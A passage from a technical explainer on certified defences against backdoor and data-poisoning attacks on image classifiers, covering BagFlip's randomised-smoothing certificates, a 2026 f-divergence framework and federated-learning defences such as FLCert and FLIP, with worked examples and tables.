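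There is little evidence for this. The survey lists three methods with L1 limits, but the benchmark left out two of them and ran the third, Neural Cleanse, only on CIFAR-10. The survey also classifies AWN as an L2 method, although the formula it prints for AWN has an L1 limit. The methods also differ in other ways. Neural Cleanse prunes neurons after finding a pattern, while SAU, an L2 method and one of the most consistent performers, retrains the model on altered images. The results show that an L1 limit is not enough to make a defence work, but they don't isolate the effect of the norm.

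A more basic problem in this setting is that the defender has no triggered images, and so can't measure the ASR after a repair to tell whether it worked. This uncertainty is serious because most of the sixteen methods gave very different results across attacks, datasets and networks.

### A guarantee against every small trigger

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. Randomised smoothing can provide one by adding random noise to an input many times and taking the most common prediction. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) explains why doing this only at test time does not stop a backdoor. Smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one in question, but a poisoned model can be wrong about all of them, so noise has to be added to the training data as well.

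Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, therefore treat training and prediction as a single procedure A(D, x), which takes a training set D and a test input x and returns a label. For limits r and s, their certificate guarantees that

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

for every D′ that differs from D in at most r examples, with at most s changed elements in each, and every x′ that differs from x in at most s elements. If the attacker may also change labels, a changed label counts as one of the s elements. The elements must come from a finite set of values, such as black and white.

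The certificate covers every location, shape and choice of trigger values within the limits, including scattered pixels. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. If D is already poisoned within the limits, the certificate also guarantees that the clean version would have given the same prediction.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw k training examples at random, allowing repeats.
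2. Keep each element with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with a random different value. Do the same to the test input.
3. Train a model on the noisy examples and classify the noisy test input.
4. Repeat many times and return the most common label.

The first step, called bagging, leaves most of the altered examples out of each bag. If an attacker alters 600 of 60,000 training examples and each bag holds k = 100, a bag contains one altered example on average, and 37% of bags contain none. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives certificates from this step alone, but they do not cover a trigger on the test input.

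The second step makes the remaining altered examples harder to distinguish from the originals. Take a training set of two images with one black pixel each, and let the attacker turn the second image's pixel white. Each bag holds one image, ρ is 0.8, and the test input stays the same. The learner then receives one of four things:

| Training data after noise | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack |
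|---|---|---|
| First image, black | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First image, white | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second image, black | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second image, white | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose 95% of the runs without the attack return the label "cat". The proof assumes nothing about which runs make up the other 5%, so it uses the worst case, where they all fall in the last row. These runs make up half of that row, and the attack raises their probability from 0.05 to 0.2. "Cat" still gets 80% of the vote in this case, so the prediction is certified.

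If only 75% of the runs return "cat", the other 25% can fill the whole last row and 0.15 of the first two. The attack raises their probability to 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so "cat" could lose and there is no certificate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two probability distributions apart, no other arrangement is worse.

### How quickly the guarantee weakens

The same argument shows how much agreement a larger trigger requires. The table assumes a black-and-white image, two classes and an attacker who changes only the test input. It gives the share of the vote that the winning label must exceed:

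| Pixels the attacker may change | Noise flips 20% of pixels | Noise flips 40% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 88.9% |

At the lower noise level, a defender practically cannot certify a prediction against a nine-pixel trigger. Even if all 1,000 models agreed, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share was above about 99.3%, which is below the required share. The higher noise level makes the requirement achievable, but the models then have to classify images in which two pixels in five are wrong. Each altered training example in a bag can add as many as s changed elements, which raises the requirement further.

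### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the procedure both classifies correctly and certifies for the stated limits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four separate limits on the attacker: the number of altered examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Its method reproduces BagFlip's L0 certificates exactly and needs less computation when the budget is small.

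BagFlip can certify against changed labels only if the features have as many possible values as there are classes, which rules out black-and-white images of ten digits. The newer method also removes this restriction.

Their backdoor experiments use L2 limits instead of L0, and the attacker can't change labels. Certified accuracy was above 45% on a two-class version of MNIST with 2% of training examples altered and an L2 limit of 1 on both training and test images. An earlier method, which adds noise without bagging, had essentially zero certified accuracy once more than 0.5% of the examples were altered.

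If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 1 allows one pixel to go from black to white, four pixels to change by 0.5 each, or a hundred to change by 0.1 each. Changing nine pixels from black to white gives an L2 norm of 3, far outside the limit. So the 45% figure covers many faint triggers and very few bold ones. The proof does not cover the other 55% of images, but an attack would not necessarily succeed on them.

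Bagging makes the difference because the poison in a bag adds up. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certificate depends on

√(c + 1)/σ,

where c is the number of altered examples in the bag, and both L2 limits are 1. One altered example gives 1.4/σ, but 600 in an unsampled training set give 24.5/σ. To compensate, the defender would need about 17 times as much noise, which would ruin the images.

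This requires a lot of training. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also certifies training and prediction together. One version of its method adds noise to the gradients during training and to the test input, and leaves the training data unchanged.

### Changed elements and malicious clients

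A limit on changed elements does not constrain a malicious client. Five such clients with 500 images each can change any number of elements in all 2,500 images. They can also send an update that no training data would produce, and BagFlip's definition does not cover such updates.

FLCert's guarantee instead assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients, whatever data or updates they use, but it does not cover a trigger on the test input. This matters for attacks like DPOT, whose triggers often work even on an unpoisoned model. BagFlip's certificate covers such triggers if they are small enough, because it allows for limited changes to the test input with or without poisoning.

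The defences also differ in what the defender must be able to see:

| Defence | What the defender needs | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, and Tao and colleagues' search | The finished model and some clean images | No guarantee |
| BagFlip | The training set, control of training, and the test input | Altered examples, and changed elements in each example and in the test input |
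| Rose and Oprea's method | The same as BagFlip | Altered examples, with separate limits on features, labels and the test input |
| FLCert | The clients' updates, kept in separate groups | Malicious clients |

A federated server can run Neural Cleanse if it has some clean images, but it can't run BagFlip as designed, because it never sees the clients' data. It could ask the clients to sample their data and add the noise themselves, but malicious clients could refuse.

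*FLIP* (2022) relies instead on the honest clients, whose training is meant to weaken the backdoor. To check its theory, the paper used a logistic regression model and a single-shot attack. It reports that the number of rejected samples fell from 5,816 to 476 out of 9,020 triggered images, and from 8,843 to 8,458 out of 10,000 clean images. These counts make more sense as successful attacks and correct classifications, respectively. On that reading, the ASR fell from 64% to 5% and clean accuracy from 88% to 85%.
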